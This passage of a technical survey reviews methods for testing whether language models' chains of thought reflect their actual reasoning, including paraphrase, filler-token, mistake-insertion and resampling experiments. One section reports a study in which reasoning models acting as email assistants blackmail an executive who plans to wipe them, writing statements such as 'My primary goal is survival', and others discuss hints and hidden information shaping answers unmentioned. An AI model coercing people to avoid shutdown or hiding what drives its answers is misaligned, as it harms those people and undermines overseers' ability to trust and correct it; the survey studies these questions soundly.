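Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original on almost all of the eight tasks, however much of the chain the paraphraser had changed. Hidden information in the wording is therefore unlikely to explain why reasoning helped this model. The result can't show whether the reasoning was post-hoc, because a model that ignores its chain will pass whatever the chain contains. On ARC Easy, for example, accuracy was 96% with or without a chain, so a pass there is almost uninformative. A pass on AQuA, where the chain raised accuracy by 15 points, is much more informative. Even there, the model itself writes the rest of the chain after the paraphrased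 part and could put hidden information back into those later sentences.

### Reasoning models are sensitive to style

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a larger test on nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each chain at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue eight times. The edits were:

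- rewording the whole chain so far
- adding a correct step written by another model
- inserting random characters into the last step
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical statement
- replacing the last step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The models usually still reached the correct answer. Rewording, which should have been one of the most harmless edits, did the most damage overall. These are robustness scores for six of the models on mathematics, where 1 means that the model always recovered:

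| Model | Correct step added at 10% | Wrong step added at 10% | Reworded at 10% | Reworded at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.779 | 0.962 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.804 | 0.944 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.832 | 0.971 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

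Four of these models did much worse after an early rewording than after a wrong step. Rewording barely affected EXAONE and QwQ, but other edits affected them more. EXAONE scored only 0.487 with unrelated reasoning inserted 10% of the way through its chain of thought, and QwQ scored 0.765 with a Wikipedia paragraph inserted 90% of the way through.

von Recum and colleagues trace the damage to lost expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?". In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The paraphraser removed many of these, and the models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 7.6% of the next 20 sentences. All the other edits made doubt more frequent. After rewording, seven of the nine models wrote shorter chains, by 22% to 62% on average, which fits the idea that they checked less. The other two wrote chains more than three times as long as before.

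Restoring an expression of doubt helped only a little. Adding "Wait" after an early rewording raised recovery on the logic problems by 3.0 percentage points, while adding it after a late one raised recovery by 0.2 points. A single word may be too little to bring back the old style, or doubt may be only part of the explanation.

Changes in meaning cannot explain the whole effect either. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals. Even if every faulty paraphrase led to a wrong answer, that would explain a loss of only about 7 points, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 18 points lower after an early rewording than after an added correct step. Unlike the paraphraser that Lanham and colleagues used, this one also saw the problem, which should have made its paraphrases more helpful.

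A model can therefore fail the paraphrase test even if its wording contains no hidden information about the answer, because the wording may still affect how carefully the model continues. A paraphraser that kept every expression of doubt would help to distinguish this effect from hidden information.

### Filler text

A chain might help a model simply by giving it more tokens over which to compute. Filler tests this by replacing the chain with text that carries no information about the question. If F is a filler text as long as the chain C, comprehensiveness splits into two parts:

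p(A | Q, C) − p(A | Q) = [p(A | Q, C) − p(A | Q, F)] + [p(A | Q, F) − p(A | Q)]

The first bracket is the contribution of the chain's content, and the second is the contribution of the extra tokens. In the example about Maya's pens, the probability of the answer 15 was 0.96 with the chain and 0.40 without it. If the probability were 0.45 with dots in place of the chain, the content would contribute 0.51 and the extra tokens 0.05.

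Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with repeated ellipses. For each question, they varied the length of this filler in steps of five tokens, from zero to the length of the longest of the question's 100 chains. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks and fell slightly on some, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike the training data. Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning.

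That conclusion was about one model. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that models can learn to use dots to solve a problem. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 01, 73 and 36 qualify because 0 + 7 + 3 = 10 and 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. With dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it failed on longer lists, even with five times as many training steps.

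This task suits dots because the work can happen in parallel. The network can add one pair of items at each dot, use the next layer to look for a matching third item, and collect the results at the answer. The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included chains that listed the sums of pairs. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in ordinary reasoning, did not teach it to do this.

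Filler dots also have theoretical limits. A transformer without a chain can solve only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, and Pfau and colleagues explain that adding a reasonable number of dots does not change this. Dots let the model do more work in parallel, but a real chain lets it write down a result and build on it. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a stronger limit for an idealised transformer deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A full chain for this task grows in proportion to the string's length, but a chain of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

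### Newer models gain from filler without special training

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics questions immediately, with or without a sequence of counting numbers after the question. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, adding the numbers 1 to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, adding the numbers 1 to 100 raised the model's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%.

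Filler helped much less than real reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason, and filler accounts for about 6 of the 45 points it gained. Longer filler did not help more, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did not improve significantly on the arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although repeating the problem ten times raised its score to 68.3%.

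Studies differ on which models benefit most from filler. Greenblatt found larger gains in more capable models, but *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller models benefited more on question answering and mathematics. The benefit also depends on the task. DeepSeek V3 did not improve significantly with filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, but Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

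Brauer and colleagues also looked for the computation in the model's internal states at the filler positions, by translating those states into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second appeared later. Their sum appeared just before the answer, but only when the model answered correctly.

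To check whether the model used these states, they replaced the states at the filler positions with ones from a similar system of equations with a different solution. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% it became the other system's answer. Most of the changed answers were therefore wrong for both systems, but the other system's answer also rose from a typical rank of 236 to 15 among the model's candidates, which random damage to the states would not explain.

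Filler can help even when the model does not use it to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. In one model, Qwen3-235B, they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question, and the gain on multiplication without worked examples remained. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by shifting the model's attention or the position of the answer. Filler can also do harm for reasons unrelated to computation. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to almost zero, often because the model stopped giving short answers.

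The 2023 result therefore does not apply to current models, and testers need to measure the effect of filler for each model and task. Even a real gain from filler shows only that a model can do unwritten computation while processing empty text, not that it does so while writing an ordinary chain.

### Inserting a mistake

For the mistake test, Lanham and colleagues had a second model write a wrong version of one sentence in the chain. They kept the chain before that sentence, put in the wrong version, and discarded everything after it. The tested model then wrote the rest of the chain and answered.

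In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplies the two figures and picks 7.2%. The altered chain gives the second figure as 20%, and the model goes on to calculate 6%. Because 6% is not an option, it picks 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer.

The scores, calculated as an AOC like those for early answering, were highest on AQuA (0.52) and LogiQA (0.31) and lowest on ARC Easy (0.07). They were higher than the early-answering scores on all eight tasks. The order of the tasks was the same except for HellaSwag and MMLU, whose early-answering scores were equal after rounding.

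The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have been real mistakes, which lowers the score. But the tested model also samples a new ending, which can change the answer even without a mistake and so raise the score. A useful control would let the model continue from the same point with the original sentence in place. As with corrupted steps, an unchanged answer may also mean that the model corrected the mistake, as the reasoning models above usually did.

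### The sentence that states the answer

Many other studies corrupt part of a chain but keep the text after it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that such tests mostly locate the sentence that states the answer. The study used worked solutions to GSM8K problems ending in "The answer is X". Garcia split each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by changing numbers and swapping operations, for example plus for minus. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters:

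| Chain | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Final third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer sentence | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.210 |
| Without the answer sentence | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.897 | 0.920 |

The first row suggests that the model relies entirely on the final steps. Once the answer sentence is gone, the drop from corrupting the final third shrinks from 0.760 to 0.040, a factor of 19, and the middle third matters most. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.760 comes from 100 or 300 problems.)

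The pattern reverses in chains that never state the answer. On 60 artificial problems with such chains, corrupting the first third lowered the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 0.800 to 0.033, while corrupting the final third lowered it only to 0.700.

Removing the answer sentence can also cause problems. Garcia replaced it with a placeholder, and one version, which said that the computation would be verified, caused Qwen 2.5-7B to give answers with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. With a more neutral placeholder, the model's accuracy on intact chains still fell from 0.606 to 0.273. Garcia therefore also compared results on the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the final third of the chain reduced accuracy by 0.974 with the answer sentence and by 0.105 without it.

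### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer sentence

A second experiment kept the reasoning correct and changed only the final sentence, so that it stated a wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy, correct sentence | Accuracy, wrong sentence | Share following the wrong sentence | Accuracy without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
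| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The effect almost disappears at 32 billion parameters, but it falls less steeply than the table suggests, because Garcia used a more forceful wrong ending for some of the smaller models, including Qwen 2.5-7B. With the same ending for all three sizes, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong sentence in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Garcia tested only one model of the largest size, and much larger commercial models remain untested.

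The 32-billion-parameter model also answered every problem correctly without the answer sentence, and corrupting any third of the chain then lowered its accuracy by at most 0.02. The answer sentence still affected the corruption test for Qwen 2.5-14B, although this model rarely followed a wrong answer sentence. Corrupting the final third of the chain lowered its accuracy by 0.17 with the sentence and by 0.02 without it.

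Whether a model follows a wrong answer depends on the answer's position as well as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in only 2% of cases. The version of this model without instruction training followed a wrong final sentence in 90% of cases, so instruction training is not the main cause of the effect. The effect also occurs with a model's own chains, where Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong sentence in 69% of cases.

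The reasoning still had some influence. In another experiment with Qwen 2.5-3B, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer sentence separately. When the answer sentence was correct, accuracy was 1.00 after correct reasoning and 0.95 after corrupted reasoning. When the answer sentence was wrong, accuracy was 0.40 after correct reasoning and 0.02 after corrupted reasoning. Garcia stresses the small difference when the answer sentence was correct, but the larger difference when it was wrong shows that correct reasoning often led the model to the right answer anyway.

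The model also needed its reasoning to find the answer. When Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B while it was writing its own chains, accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete chains. A model can thus work through a problem step by step and still take the answer from the last sentence when it reads the finished chain. A corruption test on finished chains measures only how the model gets an answer from a chain that is already written.

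### Three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption studies:

1. Measure accuracy on the question alone, and interpret the results only if the chain improves it significantly.
2. Record where the chains state the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the chains end with an answer sentence, the tester should repeat the third step without that sentence. If the most sensitive position then shifts, the first result depended on where the answer appeared.

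Garcia presents the Qwen 2.5-3B results as a rerun of the method of Lanham and colleagues, but when Garcia corrupts the first third, the original answer sentence stays at the end for the model to copy. In the 2023 mistake test by Lanham and colleagues, the model writes a new ending, so a mistake can carry through to a new answer sentence. The objection therefore applies mainly to tests that keep the later text, including the leave-one-out score. It may also affect early answering, because the answer sentence is usually one of the first removed. On AQuA, some of the late rise in the match rate may come from the model reading its stated answer.

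## Later steps depend on earlier ones

A model generates each step in a chain of thought with the earlier steps as input, so the text after a step may contain results that the model would not have reached without it. A tester who removes a step therefore has to decide what to do with the later text. This problem does not arise when deleting a word from a film review, because the other words were not derived from it.

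### One step, three scores

Suppose the question is "a + 4 = 7, and b is twice a. What is b + 1?" and the model writes "a = 3; b = 2a = 6; answer b + 1 = 7". Whenever "a = 3" is in place, the model goes on to answer 7. A tester could measure the contribution of "a = 3" in three ways (the numbers are invented):

- **Keep the rest.** Delete "a = 3", leave the later steps as they are and ask for the answer. The model reads "b + 1 = 7" and answers 7 as before, so the drop is 0. This is the step's direct effect, its influence when the later steps stay fixed. The leave-one-out score measures effects of this kind.
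- **Let the model continue.** Delete "a = 3" and everything after it, and have the model write the rest afresh 100 times. In 80 of these continuations it starts by working out again that a = 3, and all 80 reach 7. Of the other 20, 16 reach 7. The rate is 0.96 and the drop is 0.04. This is the total effect, which includes changes in the later steps.
- **Keep the content out.** Do the same, but whenever the model writes that a = 3, discard that sentence and everything after it, and sample again from that point until the content stays absent. If only 20 of 100 such chains reach 7, the drop is 0.80.

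All of these scores are correct. Once the model had written the later steps, it no longer needed to read "a = 3". It would nearly always have written that step anyway, but it could rarely solve the problem without it.

The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. Suppose the later steps had read "b = 2a; the answer is b + 1", with no numbers. If "a = 3" were deleted, the model would have to work out a without writing it down, and the direct effect might be 0.30. The total effect would still be 0.04, because a model that is free to continue usually restores the missing step.

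The difference between direct and total effects is clearest for sentences that state the answer. The small models that Garcia tested often copied a final answer sentence even when it contradicted the reasoning, so its direct effect was large. The total effect of such a sentence is usually tiny, because by that point the model was going to give that answer anyway. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examine chains in which a model decides whether to interview a job applicant. Chains containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a "no" decision 99% of the time, but writing the sentence hardly changes the decision.

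### Altering a step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured total effects on a large scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, cut the chain there and let the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. On the other benchmarks they changed the argument, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option. Another language model then judged whether the tested model had ignored the error, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google:

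| Benchmark | Accuracy without edits (%) | Ignored the error (%) | Corrected it (%) | Followed it to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The last column is the most reliable, because whether the judge counted a continuation as ignoring or correcting an error depended heavily on the judge's prompt. Among continuations that recovered, the share counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of that prompt.

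Jia and Mu conclude that chains matter more on harder tasks. They attribute 98.8% of the explained variation in how often models follow errors to the task and 0.8% to the kind of edit. But the kind of edit seems to have mattered a great deal on at least one task, the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, where altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases and altered arguments in at most 24.2%.

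They also take recovery as a sign that the written chain did not determine the answer. But a model may recover by writing the correct step again, as in 80 of the 100 continuations in the example, and its answer then does depend on the step's content.

### Forced answers favour calculations, resampling favours plans

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compared two ways of scoring every sentence in a chain. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, giving 20 chains that averaged 144 sentences.

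The simpler score resembles early answering. The tester interrupts the model just before and just after a sentence, demands an answer 100 times at each point, and compares the two sets of answers. Let C_i be the first i sentences of the chain, and let p_now be the distribution of answers that the model gives when interrupted:

forced-answer importance = KL( p_now(A | Q, C_(i−1)) ‖ p_now(A | Q, C_i) )

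The other score, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish its reasoning:

1. Sample 100 continuations from just before sentence s_i. In each one, the model writes some sentence T_i in its place and then the rest of a chain.
2. Sample 100 continuations from just after s_i.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 in which T_i means much the same as s_i. A small network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median.
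4. Compare the answers:

counterfactual importance = KL( p(A′ | T_i unlike s_i) ‖ p(A) )

Here A′ is the answer after T_i, and A is the answer after s_i. Without the filter in step 3, the score is called resampling importance. In the example, the filter removes the 80 continuations that begin with "a = 3" again. Of the remaining 20, 16 reach 7, so the drop rises from 0.04 to 0.20. The drop is still well below 0.80 because the model can work out that a = 3 later in the chain.

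The two scores rank sentences differently. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers. Counterfactual importance ranked plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, above calculations and recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Forced answers probably change at a calculation because it brings the model closer to a number it can state. But once the model has chosen a method, it will do the calculation in nearly every continuation, so resampling attributes the effect to the choice of method. Forced answers cannot show the effect of that choice when the result is still several calculations away. The True Thinking Score of Zhao and colleagues has the same limitation.

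Estimates of counterfactual importance are less precise for calculations, because the model tends to write them again in similar words and the filter then leaves few continuations to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates are noisy when fewer than about ten remain. However, small samples tend to inflate estimates of KL divergence, which would raise the scores of calculations, so they are unlikely to explain why plans rank above calculations.

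### A problem where one plan changed the answer

In the main example in *Thought Anchors*, a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each base-16 digit, which gives 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

When Bogdan and colleagues resampled from successive points, accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13, which introduced the idea of converting the number to decimal first. The model then calculated that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19 and so needs 19 binary digits.

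Forced answers do not show that sentence 13 is important, because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point and accuracy is still 0. Step deletion would probably not show it either, since the later sentences carry out the conversion and state the result even when the plan in sentence 13 is removed.

The example also shows why the filter is needed. One alternative the model wrote in place of sentence 13 also proposed converting to decimal, and it led to the right answer. Counting it as a chain without the plan would make the plan look less important. Another alternative began converting the digits to binary one by one and led to a wrong answer.

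Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects between sentences. They kept the text of the chain fixed, blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The average rank correlation between these direct effects and the effects found by resampling was 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains, but it is too weak for one measure to replace the other.

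### Content that comes back

Counterfactual importance replaces a sentence only once, so the model can express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues address this with a measure they call resilience, the number of removals a sentence's content survives. They compute it as follows:

1. Discard the sentence and everything after it, and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the original.
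3. If the two are similar enough, discard the new sentence and everything after it, and let the model continue from there.
4. Repeat until the content no longer appears or a maximum number of rounds is reached.

They then compare answers using only continuations from which the content has disappeared:

counterfactual++ importance = KL( p(A′ | no sentence from T_i onwards resembles s_i) ‖ p(A) )

This corresponds to keeping the content out in the example, where the drop was 0.80.

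Macar and colleagues applied it to a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon and that he is having an affair. They studied 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some contain statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival."

These statements had the lowest resilience of any sentence type, surviving only about one to four rounds. Removing their content hardly changed what the models did, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. Ordinary counterfactual importance, which does not account for repetition, had shown little difference between sentence types.

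Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements justify the decision more than cause it, but don't regard this as definitive evidence about the models' motives. One reason for caution is that the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, so a model could act on that threat without writing about it.

The result also depends on how well the software judges similarity. A measure of general meaning may rate "a = 3" and "a = 4" as nearly identical, although only one leads to the right answer. It may also miss the same idea expressed in very different words, and so count content as absent when it is still there.

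### Edits the model could have written itself

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. Resampled sentences are on-policy because the model generates them there, while handwritten sentences and text from other chains are generally off-policy.

Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. They then checked whether the text right after the insertion responded to it. The table shows how often it did not:

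| Source of the inserted sentence | No local effect, blackmail (%) | No local effect, whistleblowing (%) | No local effect, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's chain | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about 25% of off-policy sentences and 11% of resampled ones. Both kinds of insertion changed the model's immediate plan at similar rates, 62% to 65% for off-policy sentences and 67% for resampled ones. But off-policy sentences changed the final blackmail rate very little, while some resampled ones eliminated blackmail altogether. The models may often have returned to their original plan after an off-policy insertion.

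Mathematics was an exception, in that the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

The comparison does not isolate naturalness, because resampled sentences can also be more specific. In one example, the model was considering whether someone might have the executive's passcode, and the resampled sentence called that idea speculative. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Some of the extra effect may come from what the resampled sentence says about the plan rather than from the model having written it.

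Off-policy edits, like erased text in classifier tests, are open to the objection that they create unnatural inputs, but the resulting error can go in the opposite direction. Unnatural inputs seemed to inflate the scores in Hase and colleagues' tests, whereas unnatural sentences often had too little effect in these chain-of-thought tests. The remedy also differs, since on-policy editing changes the edit rather than the model.

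On-policy editing cannot test text that the model would never write. Jia and Mu deliberately make off-policy changes to steps, which they defend as a stand-in for errors that reach a chain from outside, such as a faulty tool result or a retrieved document. Such changes are appropriate for that purpose but less suitable for finding out which of its own steps the model relied on.

### A hint that acts through the chain

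Resampling can also show how a part of the prompt that the chain never mentions affects the answer. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They selected 40 questions on which the remark made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each question, they picked one chain that ended in that option and never mentioned the remark.

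They then cut each chain after every sentence, placed the kept part after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. In the wider set of chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, so the hint may have reduced backtracking.

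Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In their view, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall, and the model does not simply settle on an answer and then invent a justification. But they chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any chain that ends in a given answer would probably push the model towards it. Transplanting unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the gradual increase is specific to hints.

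The result also exposes a gap in Jia, Benton and Easley's completeness measure. If a finished chain leads to the hinted answer even without the hint, the hint adds little once the chain is known. The measure then counts the chain as nearly complete, even though a reader couldn't tell that a professor's opinion had influenced the chain.

### Stated dependence and measured dependence

In most chains, the text suggests which steps depend on which. For example, "b = 2a = 6" depends on "a = 3", and the answer 7 depends on "b = 6". Liu and colleagues compare these apparent dependencies with the model's actual dependence on its earlier steps. They extend the idea of a smallest supporting set from the answer to every step.

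A separate language model reads the chain and lists, for each step and for the answer, a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. Call this set S_i for step i, and let E_i be all the earlier steps. Liu and colleagues then calculate how strongly the tested model would have predicted each word of step i in three conditions: with all the earlier steps, with only the supporting ones, and with none. The question is always present. For each step they compute

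D1_i = the sum, over the tokens of step i, of KL( p(token | Q, E_i) ‖ p(token | Q, S_i) )

D2_i = the sum, over the tokens of step i, of KL( p(token | Q, S_i) ‖ p(token | Q) )

In every condition, the model also sees the part of step i that comes before the token. D1 measures dependence on steps outside the stated support, and D2 measures the contribution of the support itself. Adding up each quantity over all steps and the answer gives

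unfaithful share = D1 / (D1 + D2)

Suppose D1 is 0.02 and D2 is 0.48 for the answer 7. The unfaithful share at the answer is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.48) = 0.04. D1 resembles ERASER's sufficiency, with the supporting steps as the rationale, although the question stays in place. D1 is low if the supporting steps alone lead to nearly the same prediction as the full chain.

The word "unfaithful" is sometimes harsh. For example, a model is marked down for using "a = 3" to recheck that b is 6, because "b = 6" is enough to justify the answer.

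To validate the score, Liu and colleagues added private information to the prompt and told the model not to mention it. In one condition, the information was that an expert endorsed the model's original answer. For Qwen3-30B, this raised the unfaithful share at the answer from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require several facts, but it did not raise the share for the whole chain. In another condition, the information was an outline of the solution. The share for the whole chain then rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the multi-fact questions, but only from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH.

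These changes occur where expected, but they may not reflect more hidden dependence between steps. The private information is part of the question, so it is present in all three conditions. If it makes the answer easy to predict without any steps, D2 shrinks, and the unfaithful share can rise even if D1 stays the same.

The rank correlation between unfaithfulness at the answer and uncertainty was between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Part of this correlation may come from the measure itself, because when the model is almost certain of its answer in every condition, the conditions can hardly differ and D1 is close to zero. The link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers was weaker, and for Qwen3-30B it differed in direction between datasets. That model's incorrect answers had a slightly lower unfaithful share than its correct ones on the two mathematics sets and a higher share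 on the multi-fact questions.

Which language model read the chain made little difference. Results from three models were largely the same on which steps supported which, and their whole-chain shares on MATH ranged from 19.2% to 20.9%. The format of the chain mattered more. Most experiments had the model write numbered steps with fixed fields. When it could write freely, the share at the answer on MATH was 9.2%, about three times as high as with the fixed format, so scores for differently formatted chains are not comparable.

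The same structure also shows which steps do not lead to the answer at all. Removing all of them and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a step's importance can be read from its text. They define importance as advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

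advantage = p(A | Q, C_i) − p(A | Q, C_(i−1))

Here A is the model's original answer, and the model finishes its reasoning in both conditions. For "a = 3", the advantage would be 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04. Unlike the KL divergence, advantage can be negative and doesn't measure shifts in probability among other answers.

They estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at every step and called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1 with at least 95% confidence. Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode turned off.

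Two similar sentences from one geometry solution show how hard it is to recognise which sentences affect the final answer. When the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, the probability of its final answer does not change. When it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues had language models with up to 32 billion parameters rate the advantage of each step from the text. They scored the ratings by precision averaged over all levels of recall, a measure on which random ratings get about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would not reach 1, because the labels are estimates. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the realistic maximum on test data similar to the training set.

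Training helped mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the realistic maximum of 0.6. On chains that ended in the right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a maximum of 0.51 to 0.64. Du and colleagues note that even the higher scores may be inflated, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

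The finding agrees with that of Nikankin and colleagues, whose classifiers recognised important steps from a model's internal states much better than Gemini did from the text. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the states came from the step alone, without the question and earlier steps. A step's importance therefore seems to depend on both its content and what the model wrote before it. Stronger judges than those in these two studies may do better.

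Advantage also shows when a prompt has determined the answer before the reasoning begins. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about moral disputes and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt included a hint that the author was not in the wrong. Checking whether a chain mentions the hint would miss this, because a chain can mention it and still contain no step that changes the outcome.

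### The cost and limits of resampling

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence in a 144-sentence chain means generating 14,400 continuations. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, so if a typical continuation is half that long, scoring one chain takes about 30 million tokens. Deleting each sentence in turn and asking for the answer takes only 144 short runs.

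Even 100 continuations give only a rough estimate. When the model gives an answer about half the time, the difference between two sets of 100 has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a ten-point effect for a single sentence could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues gain precision by looking for lasting jumps in the probability, which combines data from neighbouring steps. For the job applications, Macar and colleagues sampled 500 chains for each version of a résumé, continued each chain once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. This gives the average effect of a type of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence in a particular chain.

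Resampling also cannot identify important steps when the outcome never varies. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly evaluates a logical expression from any point in its chain. A step that works out part of the expression may be necessary for the solution, but its advantage is zero because the model would have worked out that part anyway. This is why Bogdan and colleagues chose problems the model only sometimes solved. Their ranking of sentence types may not hold for problems the model nearly always solves.

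## Answers recomputed without the stated reasoning

A model that can solve a problem from any starting point will give the same answer after almost any edit to its chain. In the question about Maya's pens, the stronger model gave 15 a probability of 0.96 with its chain and 0.94 from the question alone, so comprehensiveness was 0.02. The score would be the same whether the model reached 15 while reading the question and wrote the chain afterwards, or did no arithmetic until it wrote "24 − 9 = 15" and then copied the result.

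### Backup causes

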